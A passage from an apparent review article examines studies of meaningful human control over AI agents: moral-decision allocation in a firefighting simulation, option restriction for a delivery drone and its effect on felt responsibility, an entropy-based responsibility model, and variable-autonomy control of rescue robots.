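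The experts disagreed more about outcomes. Two saw better and more ethical results as one reason for wanting human control. Another questioned whether results could be used to assess control, but eventually accepted them as possible "indirect evidence". A single result proves little, because a supervisor in full control can make a terrible decision and a team can save everyone by luck. A record of many situations is more informative. The experts also pointed out that the person in control need not be the operator, because a designer may have meaningfully influenced the situation beforehand.

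This was one discussion among five people, and a single researcher coded the transcript. The discussion shows which objections specialists raise, but not how common they are in the field.

### Hits, misses and needless interventions

Verhagen and colleagues use signal detection theory to classify how a supervisor responds to the decisions an agent keeps. The theory describes how well people notice a signal among distractions, and the signal here is a morally sensitive decision that the agent has wrongly kept.

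| Decision kept by the agent | Supervisor takes it back | Supervisor leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Morally sensitive | Hit | Miss |
| Not morally sensitive | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Two rates follow from these counts:

hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

true discovery rate = hits / (hits + false alarms)

The hit rate is the share of necessary interventions that the supervisor makes. The true discovery rate is the share of the supervisor's interventions that are necessary.

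Suppose an agent keeps ten decisions, four of which it should have handed over. The supervisor takes back three of these four and two of the other six. That makes three hits, one miss, two false alarms and four correct rejections. The hit rate is 3/4, or 75%, and the true discovery rate is 3/5, or 60%.

Two of the experts held that the hit rate matters for meaningful human control and the true discovery rate does not. They reasoned that a needless intervention keeps the human aware and responsible, whereas a miss leaves a moral decision with a machine that misjudged it. This argument is reasonable for a single decision, but less so for a whole shift. A supervisor who takes back all ten decisions has a hit rate of 100% and a true discovery rate of 40%, but is doing all the work the agent was meant to take over. Enough false alarms can also overload the operator, and all five experts agreed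 that misses caused by overload indicate a lack of control, because the operator's capacity is then lower than their responsibility.

A supervisor can also achieve a high hit rate by intervening often without noticing anything. One who takes back three in four decisions at random will, on average, match the 75% above, but will also take back 75% of the decisions that could have stayed with the agent. The supervisor in the example takes back only two of six such decisions, or 33%. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker propose signal detection theory for human oversight because it separates the ability to detect errors from a general readiness to respond.

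Participants who saw possible consequences took back more decisions. They may have recognised sensitive decisions better, or they may have been more willing to take back any decision. Hit and false alarm rates for each group would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

The experts added that the reason for a miss matters as much as the miss. If an operator had no way to know that a decision was sensitive, the designer may be at fault. If the operator lacked experience, training may help. Verhagen and colleagues therefore proposed interviewing people after the simulation about why they had not intervened.

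### Five components and two pauses

For the experiment, the researchers split one aspect of the cascade, understanding and using the system, into two components, bringing the total to five. They also replaced the evaluators' ratings with a separate measure for each component.

| Component | Measure | Original scale |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced control | Mean answer to seven statements, for example about time pressure and discomfort | 1 to 5 |
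| Situation awareness | Share of correct answers about the fire | 0 to 1 |
| Understanding of the agent | Share of correct answers about the agent | 0 to 1 |
| Correct intervention | Share of correct behaviour under rules based on the allocation thresholds | 0 to 1 |
| Sense of responsibility | Mean of two ratings, one of the participant's own responsibility for bad outcomes and one of the agent's | 1 to 7 |

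The combined score uses experienced control to represent operational control, the first aspect of the cascade. Evaluators of a car check operational control by asking whether anyone is steering, but experienced control measures something different, because its seven statements, adapted from the triage experiment with professionals, concern how the task felt. Four of them correspond to statements that Van den Bosch and colleagues used for moral load. A supervisor who feels uncomfortable about sending firefighters into danger may therefore get a lower score for control, although the discomfort could come from taking the decision seriously.

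The researchers measured situation awareness and understanding of the agent with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The simulation stops, the participant answers questions about what is happening, and the task resumes. This avoids relying on participants' own opinions of their awareness, and they answer before they have had time to forget. However, each pause interrupts the work and may give an overloaded supervisor a rest.

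In the firefighting task, the pauses came after five and ten minutes. Each time, participants answered eight multiple-choice questions, four about the fire and four about the agent. The questions covered all three levels of situation awareness. For example, participants had to say how many victims the team had rescued, which feature helps determine whether firefighters can safely enter, and what to decide if the agent finds three mildly injured people in a burning office while smoke spreads fast. Verhagen and colleagues had originally proposed pauses at random times. Because the pauses were fixed, participants could anticipate the questions in their second building.

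The final score also left out one measure from the original proposal, the share of outcomes that follow firefighting guidelines. That measure resembles normative control in the triage study and would have had the same weakness.

### The lowest value decides

The researchers rescaled every component to run from 0 to 1 and combined the five with a nested formula. With the letters a to e standing for the components in the order of the table, it reads:

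score = min(min(min(a, b), min(c, d)), e)

"Min" means the lowest of the values in the brackets. The nesting makes no difference, because the lowest of the five values survives every comparison it enters. The formula is therefore the same as:

score = min(a, b, c, d, e)

The order of the steps doesn't affect the final score of the original cascade either. It affects only the running scores along the way.

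Here is how the formula works for an invented supervisor:

| Component | Result | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced control | 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5 | 60% |
| Situation awareness | 5 of 8 answers correct | 62.5% |
| Understanding of the agent | 3 of 8 answers correct | 37.5% |
| Correct intervention | 10 of 13 decisions | 77% |
| Sense of responsibility | 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 | 67% |

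The score is 37.5%. It would stay there if the supervisor learned to handle all 13 decisions correctly, but it would rise to 50% if they answered one more question about the agent correctly. Three more correct answers instead of one would raise understanding to 75%, but the score would reach only 60% because experienced control would then be the lowest component.

The experts worried most about failures to intervene when necessary, but a fire service that looked only at the score would conclude that the training in when to intervene had achieved nothing.

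### Which component held supervisors back

The difference between 46.90% and 50.58% is statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the kind of explanation had no detectable effect on the score (p = 0.17). The lowest of the five components set the score. This was most often understanding of the agent (39.46% of cases), followed by situation awareness and experienced control (19.05% each), sense of responsibility (12.24%) and correct intervention (10.20%).

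The quiz questions cast doubt on the apparent conclusion that supervisors most need to understand the agent better. For each building, the published list contains four questions about which victim the agent found in which office, two about when it keeps or hands over a decision, and one about what it will do next. Participants answered eight questions about the agent per building, so about half tested their memory for victims and room numbers. A supervisor can forget who was in office 07 and still know exactly when the agent will make a moral decision by itself. The two questions about keeping or handing over decisions have essentially the same answer: the agent compares the predicted moral sensitivity with its threshold. Someone can learn this without knowing when the prediction might be wrong.

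The most worrying result is that supervisors took back, on average, only 26.99% of the decisions that required intervention (the hit rate). The researchers considered an intervention necessary when the more autonomous agent kept a decision with a predicted sensitivity of 4.2 or higher. Supervisors differed widely, with a standard deviation of 29.70 percentage points.

*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* interprets the low hit rate as a sign that participants struggled to act on their responsibility. They may have, but participants who saw a prediction of 4.5 may not have known that the researchers wanted them to step in. They may also have left the decision with the agent because they trusted it, which was the main reason given in the interviews. A supervisor who considers a decision and chooses to leave it with a competent agent is exercising control, but this counts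 as a miss in the hit rate.

These misses also differ from the ones the experts discussed. In the focus group, a miss meant that the robot had mistaken a sensitive situation for an ordinary one and the operator hadn't corrected it. In the experiment, the more autonomous agent predicted a sensitivity of 4.5 and kept the decision because its designers had programmed it to, so a supervisor who objected would have been disagreeing with that policy rather than correcting an error of perception.

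The 2024 proposal included the hit rate, but the published figures imply that it was not one of the five components by itself. If it had been, nobody's score could have exceeded their hit rate, and the average score with the more autonomous agent could not have been much above 27%. That average was 46.90%, so the component for correct intervention must also include other decisions.

If the correct-intervention component covers all 13 decisions in a building, it hides most of a supervisor's failure to intervene. Suppose the more autonomous agent keeps three decisions that the supervisor should take back. A supervisor who never intervenes misses all three, for a hit rate of 0%, but still scores 77% for correct intervention because the other ten decisions stay where the rules say they belong. Their final score will then probably depend on the quiz.

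The separate components give some hints about the explanations. Among participants who saw possible consequences, correct intervention set the score in 4.00% of cases, against 10.42% with the feature chart and 16.33% with no further information. Experienced control set it more often, in 24.00% of cases against 16.67% and 16.33% respectively. Perhaps participants who saw consequences intervened better but found the work more stressful, which left the score much the same. However, the numbers are small, and 4.00% amounts to about two cases.

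All five experts had asked for the separate ratings. The published results give the average score and how often each component determined the score, but not the average for each component. A reader therefore cannot tell whether supervisors' understanding of the agents was poor or only slightly weaker than the other components.

### Ratings and quiz answers on one scale

Taking the lowest value makes sense only if 50% means about the same for every component. In the original cascade, the same evaluators rated all four aspects on one scale, so they could at least try to apply one standard. The experiment replaced their judgement with questionnaires, quizzes and logs, which made the measures more objective but removed the common standard.

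Rescaling gives the components the same endpoints, but the values in between are still not comparable. A participant who chooses the middle of the scale for every statement about experienced control gets 50%. A participant who knows nothing about the fire and guesses averages about 25%, because each question has four options. Neither result measures how much control the person has, but the formula counts the second as half as much control as the first.

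The lowest component sets the score, and the difficulty of the quiz affects which component is lowest. If the researchers replaced two of the questions about room numbers with easier ones, understanding of the agent might no longer be the lowest component for many participants. Experienced control or situation awareness would then be the lowest, and the obvious advice to designers would change from improving explanations to reducing workload, even though the supervisors and agents were the same.

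As the researchers describe it, the score for sense of responsibility rises when participants hold the agent more responsible. Participants rated separately, from 1 to 7, how responsible they held themselves and the agent for bad outcomes, and the score is the mean of the two answers. Taken literally, this gives a supervisor who accepts full responsibility and assigns none to the agent a mean of (7 + 1)/2 = 4, which is 50% after rescaling. A supervisor who also holds the agent fully responsible gets 100%. Yet Verhagen and colleagues had warned that a robot's explanations should not lead operators to hold the robot accountable.

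The researchers may have reversed the answer about the agent before averaging, in which case the first supervisor would get 100%. If they did not, nobody who gave the answers that the tracing condition seems to call for could have scored above 50% for control. The direction of scoring also matters for the seven statements about experienced control, because agreeing that one felt time pressure should lower the result and agreeing that one felt responsible should raise it.

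Even with perfect measures, the score would cover only part of meaningful human control, because Santoni de Sio and colleagues designed the cascade for the tracing condition and treated tracking separately. Verhagen and colleagues refer to Veluwenkamp's argument that tracing alone determines responsibility, which would justify leaving tracking out, but they still call the result a score for meaningful human control. A supervisor could in principle reach 100% with an agent that ignores every relevant moral reason, as long as the supervisor understands the agent, accepts responsibility for it and follows the rules for intervening.

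### How noise lowers a minimum

Every component contains some measurement error. Errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out in an average. A minimum favours components whose error is downwards, so it tends to be too low.

Suppose a supervisor's true value is 60% on all five components, and each measurement is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. This is a realistic size, because chance alone gives a quiz of eight questions a standard deviation of about 17 points for someone who knows 60% of the answers. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true value:

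expected score = 60 − 1.16 × 15 ≈ 43%

The supervisor loses 17 points without being weak on any component. If the researchers halved the error in every component by asking more questions, the expected score would rise to 51%. That increase would come entirely from better measurement, and it is more than twice the difference between the two agents.

The bias shrinks when one component is far below the others, because that component is then lowest regardless of the errors. This was probably not usually the case here, since no component determined the score even half the time, which suggests that several were often close together.

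The researchers consider scores of about 50% a sign of "moderate meaningful human control with room for improvement", given that the cascade emphasises the weakest aspects. But part of the shortfall may be noise, and there is no reference point for what counts as moderate. The experts had also warned against treating the score as a pass or fail, and thought the cascade better suited to comparing systems. A comparison can still be valid if the bias affects both systems equally.

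### An agent that leaves nothing to miss

For these two agents, the bias is unlikely to be equal, because the rules for correct intervention differ between them.

| Supervisor's behaviour | More autonomous agent (threshold 5.0) | Less autonomous agent (threshold 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes back a decision | An error below 4.2 | An error below 3.6 |
| Leaves a decision with the agent | An error from 4.2 up to 5.0 | Never an error |
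| Gives a decision to the agent | An error above 5.0 | An error above 3.5 |

The less autonomous agent keeps only decisions with a sensitivity of up to 3.5, which is below 4.2, so its supervisor has no necessary intervention to miss. Someone who does nothing for the whole task gets 100% for correct intervention with this agent, but perhaps 77% with the more autonomous one. The hit rate is undefined for the less autonomous agent because hits and misses are both zero.

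The rules also apply the standard of 4.2 inconsistently. If an agent can appropriately make decisions below 4.2, the less autonomous agent hands over too many, because it hands over those between 3.5 and 4.2. A supervisor who gives one of these back follows the standard, but the rules count this as an error. With either agent, supervisors most reliably avoid errors of excess by not changing the allocation.

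Correct intervention was the lowest component, and so set the score, in 18.92% of cases with the more autonomous agent (about 14 cases) and 1.37% with the less autonomous one (about one case). The score is therefore effectively the lowest of five components with the first agent and of four with the second. In the example of a supervisor at 60% on every component, the expected lowest of four measurements is about 45%, two points higher than for five. That difference would arise even if supervisors had the same ability with both agents, and it is more than half of the 3.68-point gap between them.

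It is uncertain how much of the difference this component accounts for. Removing it would erase the whole difference only if the 14 affected scores rose by about 19 points each, which is a lot when scores typically vary by about 12 points. But an average rise of 10 points would remove half the difference, and the rest might no longer be significant, because the p-value for the full difference is roughly 0.03.

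Workload has the opposite effect. The less autonomous agent leaves its supervisor far more decisions, and experienced control set the score in 26.03% of cases with this agent, compared with 12.16% with the more autonomous one. Some of this is a real loss of ability, because a supervisor under pressure has less time to think. But the questionnaire also gives lower control scores to people who make difficult decisions themselves than to those who let the agent make them.

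There is still a sensible argument for the lower threshold. If supervisors rarely take decisions back, an agent that hands over sensitive decisions from the start protects them better than one that relies on intervention. The hit rate of 26.99% directly supports this argument if 4.2 is the right dividing line, and the combined score adds little further support. Testing whether people supervise one agent better than the other would require both agents to keep a similar number of decisions that the supervisor ought to take back.

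## Overseeing a delivery drone with fewer and fewer options

The firefighting agents decided who would make each decision. Support software can instead leave every decision with the supervisor but reduce the options. If a drone is about to hit a tree, for example, the software could disable every button except the one that makes it climb. This prevents mistakes, but it also keeps the supervisor from using their own judgement, which others will hold them responsible for if the drone crashes.

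In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested this dilemma with a simulated delivery drone. They start from the view, common among philosophers, that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they caused or contributed to it and understood the situation well enough. A supervisor with only one working button has little influence on the outcome and may become a scapegoat.

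### Ten flights and six buttons

The researchers recruited 280 people online and analysed data from 274 of them, aged 18 to 71, who probably had little experience with drones. Faas, Bergs and colleagues had already reported the same participants' performance and motivation in *Give Me a Choice* (2024).

Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a drone flying autonomously, with readings such as altitude, battery level, wind speed and distance to the next obstacle. After 30 seconds, a sound and highlighted readings signalled a critical situation, caused by bad weather, a technical fault or an obstacle. Ten seconds later the video disappeared and six actions appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. Participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. They then explained their choice in writing and learned whether the drone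 had crashed and, if so, why.

Participants were divided into four groups, which could choose from all six actions, four, two or only one. A simulated AI greyed out the rest. In the first nine flights, only one of the six actions saved the drone, and the AI always left it selectable. The researchers made every action in the tenth flight lead to a crash so that everyone would experience at least one before answering questions about responsibility.

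Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One statement was about their own responsibility ("I was responsible for the crash of the drone"), and two more were about the responsibility of the system and its developer. Others covered causality, such as whether participants could have prevented the crash, and knowledge, such as whether they understood why it had happened.

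The researchers compared the groups with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the answers and checks whether some groups rank higher than others. With four groups, its statistic H is significant above about 7.8.

| Measure | H | One option compared with more options |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions in the first nine flights | 128.88 | More than with two, four or six |
| Decision time | 28.79 | Shorter than with two, four or six |
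| Task load | 30.71 | Lower than with four or six |
| Perceived autonomy | 38.35 | Lower than with two, four or six |
| Meaningfulness of the task | 15.52 | Lower than with two or six |
| Own responsibility for the crash | 98.87 | Lower than with two, four or six |
| Having caused the crash | 58.58 | Lower |
| Knowledge about the crash | 18.56 | Lower |
| The system's responsibility | 11.35 | Different from six |
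| The developer's responsibility | Not significant | No difference found |

### Safer only when there was nothing to choose

Participants with one option saved almost every drone in the first nine flights because the only working button was always the right one. Reducing the options from six to four or two brought no significant improvement overall.

Part of the explanation is that the researchers left selectable the wrong actions that people had picked most often in an earlier study of the same scenarios. With two options, participants therefore chose between the right action and the most common mistake. The AI had mainly removed mistakes that few people would have made.

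Fewer options may still have helped beginners. A regression by Faas and colleagues implies that on the first flight, participants with two options were right about half the time and those with six about a third of the time. By the ninth flight, both groups were right about 60% of the time. Practice seems to have made up for having more options, although some flights may also have been harder than others.

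Having only one option also made the work feel worse. After the first flight, participants with one option rated their autonomy about half a point lower than those with six, but the difference was not significant. After the fifth flight, the gap was about one point. Their sense that the task was meaningful also declined relative to the other groups after about ten minutes of work with the system. Motivation did not differ between the groups.

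Among participants who had a choice, each extra point of perceived autonomy was associated with about five percentage points more correct decisions. This does not show that autonomy improves performance, because participants learned after each flight whether they had saved the drone, and success may have made them feel more autonomous.

### Responsibility for a crash nobody could prevent

Participants with one option felt much less responsible for the final crash than the other participants. The number of options accounted for about 36% of the variation in the ranked answers, a large effect for a psychology experiment. But participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove ineffective options without making people feel less responsible, as long as they leave a meaningful choice.

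However, no choice on the tenth flight was meaningful in that sense, because all six actions led to a crash. Participants with more options could easily believe that another button would have worked, and they agreed more strongly that they had caused the crash or could have prevented it. They were wrong, and participants with one option judged their own influence more accurately.

The experiment therefore shows that the appearance of a choice is enough to make people feel responsible. The final flight gave most participants a pseudo-choice, which made no practical difference, and they still felt responsible. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this effect, and argue that oversight based on pseudo-choices should not satisfy the European Union's AI Act.

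The groups also had different records by the tenth flight. Participants with one option had almost always succeeded, while the others had crashed several drones. People who have already made several mistakes may find it easier to accept blame for another, while those who have saved nine drones by pressing the only available button have good reason to suspect the system when the tenth crashes. The researchers asked about responsibility only once, so they cannot separate the effect of the number of options from that of earlier successes and crashes.

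The abstract of *Don't blame me* states that judgements about the AI did not change between the groups, but the results report a small difference between one option and six, accounting for about 4% of the variation. On average, participants held the AI and its developer equally responsible. Faas and colleagues take this as a sign that people treated the AI as a moral agent, though most philosophers would deny that it is one. A simpler reading is that people call a system "responsible" for a crash in the sense that they might call worn brakes responsible.

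Other research found that working with AI can increase the responsibility people accept. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants. The studies described a two-member bank team that had, for example, discriminated against loan applicants. In the first study, participants imagined being one of the members and rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100. They gave themselves 47.81 if their teammate was an AI and 40.81 if it was a human. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous, which statistically explained the effect in the study that tested this explanation.

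These results are compatible with the drone study if people assign responsibility to whoever seems free to act differently. The AI appeared constrained and the human free in the bank scenario, while in the drone study the human was constrained when only one button worked. This may also help explain why professionals felt less responsible when they shared triage with an agent that acted on its own.

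### A feeling of control

Psychologists call the experience of controlling one's actions and their consequences the sense of agency. The drone study did not use a standard scale for it. The closest measures were the statements about causality and one about feeling in control of the crash, for which the paper reports no separate result.

Laboratory studies have measured the sense of agency more directly. In *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding*, Barlas and Kopp (2018) gave 22 participants between one and four arrow keys to choose from. After each key press, an arrow appeared on the screen. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants' average rating of their control over the arrow rose steadily from 3.32 with one key to 3.87 with four.

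Barlas and Kopp also measured intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. On average, participants estimated the delay between the two at 432 milliseconds with one key and 407 with four, which suggests a stronger sense of agency when they had four keys. Barlas and Obhi (2013), in *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, found the same pattern with one, three and seven buttons.

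In these experiments, people felt more in control with each added option, whereas responsibility in the drone study rose sharply from one option to two and then levelled off. The tasks are hard to compare, because in the key-pressing experiments no key was wrong and nobody was to blame. But Barlas and Kopp's participants had no more influence over the arrow with four keys than with one, since it matched the key they pressed at random, half the time. People can therefore feel more in control when they have more options, even if the options give them no more control.

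Feelings of agency and responsibility can also move in opposite directions. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. Their implicit sense of agency rose in morally difficult situations, but they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with an AI. A designer who measured only one could misjudge the other.

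Giving orders may weaken the feeling further. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports that people have no instinctive sense of agency over the results of commands they give a computer. It recommends systems that encourage people to reflect on their actions and make a deliberate judgement about responsibility. The drone's supervisors explained every decision in writing, which may have made them feel more responsible than they would in a real control room.

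### What a perfect AI leaves untested

The AI never greyed out the right action when there was one, so the experiment shows only the effects of restricting options without error. The final crash does not show what happens when the AI wrongly removes an option, because a supervisor with all six options could not have prevented it either. Testing whether supervisors can correct the AI's decision support would require a faulty AI, like the biased agent in the triage task.

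Even then, participants with one option could not have corrected it, because they could only reject the recommendation, and doing nothing also led to a crash. This group rejected the recommendation in 22 of 700 decisions. A real system could offer a safe default, such as hovering while someone investigates, which would let people exercise control by rejecting a recommendation.

Faas and colleagues caution that restriction may help less when the AI is imperfect, but it could improve the average result even with a fairly poor AI. If supervisors choose correctly 60% of the time with all six options, and an AI that leaves only one option is right 80% of the time, restriction saves 80 drones out of 100 instead of 60. But the supervisor cannot save any of the other 20, some of which an unrestricted supervisor might have saved. If the supervisor is there to catch the AI's errors, this design prevents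 that, even though it saves more drones overall.

The benefit of leaving supervisors two options depends on whether they can tell the two apart. If the AI includes the right action 95% of the time and supervisors then pick it 60% of the time, they save 57 drones out of 100, fewer than they would save with no support.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) used another simulated emergency, a game in which a wildfire spreads through a forest of 100 tiles. Each of the 1,600 players put out one burning tile per step. An imperfect AI rated every burning tile from 0 to 1, and players could choose only tiles rated within a set margin of the best, with a little randomness added. A margin of 1 allowed every burning tile, while a margin of 0 left almost no choice.

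Players did best with a margin of about 0.1, which left them several good options. They then did about 30% better than players without support and 2.3% better than the AI alone. People cannot improve on a perfect AI like the one in the drone study, so a single option is bound to give the best results there. Straitouri and colleagues did not measure how responsible players felt, so their results show only that a design that leaves people some choice can perform best.

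The drone task also does not test moral judgement. Each of the first nine situations had one correct answer, and nobody had to weigh one person's welfare against another's. In triage, an AI that greyed out the option of giving the last bed to one of two patients who needed it could impose its designers' values on the doctor.

### Calculating a supervisor's contribution

If the appearance of a choice can make people feel responsible, researchers need a measure of responsibility that doesn't rely on feelings, but the responsibility component of the firefighting score uses participants' own ratings. Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed a calculation instead in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), using autonomous weapons as their main example. They reason that meaningful human control requires a person to have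 some causal responsibility for what happens.

Their model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum runs over all possible outcomes, and p is the probability of each. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The model defines human responsibility as the share of uncertainty about the final action that remains once the machine's information and advice are known:

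responsibility = H(action given the machine's output) / H(action)

Suppose a system advises a drone supervisor to climb half the time and to land half the time, and the supervisor follows nine in ten recommendations of each kind. Someone who doesn't know the advice faces 1 bit of uncertainty about the action. For someone who knows it, the uncertainty falls to:

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47

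The supervisor's responsibility is therefore 0.47/1, or 47%. Other supervisors with the same system would get these results:

| Supervisor | Recommendations followed | Calculated responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Follows all advice | 100% | 0% |
| Follows most advice | 90% | 47% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 100% |
| Always does the opposite | 0% | 0% |

As the table shows, the calculation measures how much a person adds to the machine's output, but not whether the addition is any good. A supervisor who tosses a coin gets full responsibility because the machine has no influence on the result. Always doing the opposite of what the machine advises gets 0%, since the advice still determines the action. A supervisor who checks every case carefully and always agrees also gets 0%, the same as one who never looks.

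The formula can also be used to estimate how responsibility might have changed in the drone study, although Douer and Meyer did not apply it there. If all six actions occur equally often overall and nobody rejects them, the highest possible responsibility is log₂ k / log₂ 6, where k is the number of selectable actions. This gives 0% for one option, 39% for two, 77% for four and 100% for six. Felt responsibility did not follow this gradual rise. However, participants' actual contributions may have differed less than these maximums, because those with six options probably chose mostly among the same few tempting actions.

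The calculation measures responsibility for choosing an action, so it can assign a supervisor full responsibility for pressing a button even when every button leads to a crash. It also averages over many events and assumes that the people, the machine and the environment do not change over time. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) later developed measures for past events. Two of these apply to a single interaction, which makes them closer to what an investigator would need after one crash.

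### Comparing the calculation with what people feel

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on students in a simulated factory. Participants judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed a classification system's output. Defective items tended to be longer, but their lengths overlapped with those of intact items. The researchers varied the overlap to make the task easy for half of the 60 participants and hard for the other half. Each participant worked with two systems, a weak one that classified 69% of items correctly and a strong one that classified 87% correctly.

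The researchers first calculated how much responsibility a perfectly rational person would take, then applied the same formula to what participants actually did. Finally, participants rated how much they had relied on the system and how much it had contributed. The researchers converted these ratings into a felt-responsibility score from 1 to 7.

| Participant's own ability | System | Calculated for a rational person | Measured from behaviour | Felt (1 to 7) |
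|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The largest gap was among participants with low ability and a strong system. They should have left almost everything to the system, but they overestimated themselves and contributed nearly four times as much as a rational person would. They would have made better decisions by following the light. A second experiment with 30 students found almost the same gap, 43% against a calculated 12%.

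In that second experiment, participants also used an equally sensitive system that was far too quick to call items defective. The model predicted that they should rely on it much less and have a responsibility of 73%. Their measured responsibility rose to 85%, and their felt responsibility rose from 2.3 to 4.2. People can therefore recognise when a capable system is set up with priorities different from their own and do more of the work themselves, at least when they get feedback on every decision.

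Across the six combinations of participants and systems, average felt responsibility closely followed measured responsibility (r = 0.94). This seems to conflict with the drone study, where people felt responsible for a crash they could not have prevented. But the factory workers made 100 decisions with each system and saw after each one whether they had been right, whereas the drone supervisors judged a single crash and could not find out whether the other buttons would have saved the drone. The correlation is based on only six averages, so it is weak evidence of how well any one person judged their own contribution.

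The two studies also asked different questions. The factory scores cover how much people thought they had contributed, while the drone study asked whether they were responsible for a harmful outcome. Another factory question comes closer to the one in the drone study. Participants with low ability and a strong system rated their own contribution only 2.5 out of 7, but gave 4.3 to the statement that a human using the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Douer and Meyer put the two sets of ratings on a common scale and concluded that people judge themselves and others alike, but the unadjusted ratings suggest that people may accept that someone has to answer for a decision even when the machine has done most of the work.

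## Remote robots in disaster tasks: when control passes between operator and machine

The delivery drone's supervisor stepped in once per flight to pick a single action. An operator driving a robot through a damaged building may hand control to its software and take it back a dozen times in a few minutes. In some systems, the software can also take or return control on its own.

When control of a robot can pass between an operator and software, robotics researchers call it variable autonomy. In teleoperation, the operator steers by joystick and sees only the robot's camera image and map. In autonomous driving, the operator sets a destination and the software drives there. Only the operator can switch between these modes under human-initiative control, while under mixed-initiative control the software can too. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, proposed variable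 autonomy as a way to achieve meaningful human control.

Real disasters showed the need for such systems. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, plant workers in protective suits drove robots for hours after brief training. The robots had some autonomous abilities, but the workers steered by hand throughout because the industry did not trust those abilities. *Lessons from the Field* (2026), a report on a robot's use in an industrial emergency, still finds a significant gap between commercial robots and research platforms in functions that assist the operator.

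### Letting the operator choose

A group around Manolis Chiou at the University of Birmingham ran most of the experiments. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) first tested whether operators switch control well when they alone decide when to do it. They had already built a real maze, but daylight and battery charge varied between participants, so they recreated it in a simulator.

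Participants drove a robot from one end of the maze to the other and back. In one zone, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser scanner, which impaired autonomous driving. In another, they gave the operator a second task, which impaired teleoperation. Each participant drove once by joystick, once by setting destinations and once with a button for switching between the two. The researchers varied the order and obtained usable data from 23 people.

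Before the experiment, each participant had to complete an obstacle course in all three modes within a time limit and without a collision, while both disturbances were present. Inexperience is therefore less likely to explain poor results here than in the baseline round of the lay triage study. But the findings apply to trained operators, and the workers at Fukushima had little training.

| Mode | Time (seconds) | Collisions | Workload |
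|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 429.6 | 2.43 | 47.8 |
| Autonomous driving | 483.9 | 0.61 | 35.2 |
| Operator switches between them | 413.6 | 0.57 | 41.4 |

The workload scores come from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration. Operators were faster when they could switch modes than when they used either mode alone, and they had about as few collisions as the software. They found switching more stressful than leaving the driving to the software, but also "more fun".

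The researchers had included a zone where each mode would do badly, so sensible switching was very likely to outperform staying in one mode. Participants still had to recognise for themselves when to switch, and on average they did.

### Why operators had to compare shapes

For the second task in the maze, participants looked at ten cards, each showing two three-dimensional objects, and had to say whether the objects were identical or mirror images. This secondary task stands in for the other demands on a rescue robot's operator, such as reporting to the team leader.

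The instructions determine what a secondary task measures. In pilot tests, people told to do both tasks as well as they could either ignored the cards or guessed the answers to keep driving. Chiou and colleagues therefore told participants to put the cards first. The cards then act as a controlled disturbance, and the driving results show how well each mode works with a distracted operator. In a later experiment with similar objects, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023) told participants to put the robot first. Performance on the secondary task then indicates how much attention the driving leaves free.

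Even when the cards took priority, participants in the 2016 experiment needed 39 to 42 seconds per set while operating the robot, compared with 33 seconds without it. A waiting robot apparently takes up some attention even when people are allowed to neglect it.

This method needs care in a study of moral decisions. If researchers told triage supervisors to put the cards first and a patient then died unnoticed, the researchers could learn little from the death about how seriously the supervisors took their responsibility.

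### What makes the software switch

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, then gave the software the power to switch. Their Expert-guided Mixed-Initiative Control Switcher works in four steps:

1. A route planner, the "expert", calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its destination. It uses an idealised map without sensor noise or unexpected obstacles.
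2. The switcher compares this speed with the robot's actual speed. The difference is the error, which can be at most 0.1 metres per second because of the robot's limited acceleration.
3. It smooths the error over time, so that a brief hesitation does not count.
4. If the smoothed error is large and the robot is not reversing, control passes to whichever of the two is not driving.

The smoothing formula is:

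E(t) = 0.06 × e(t) + 0.94 × E(t − 1)

Here e(t) is the latest error and E(t) is the smoothed error. An error of about 0.07 counts as large. If a robot that was on course stops completely, the smoothed error after n updates is 0.1 × (1 − 0.94ⁿ), which passes 0.07 at the twentieth update. A robot that steadily lags by 0.06 never triggers a switch, even if it arrives very late.

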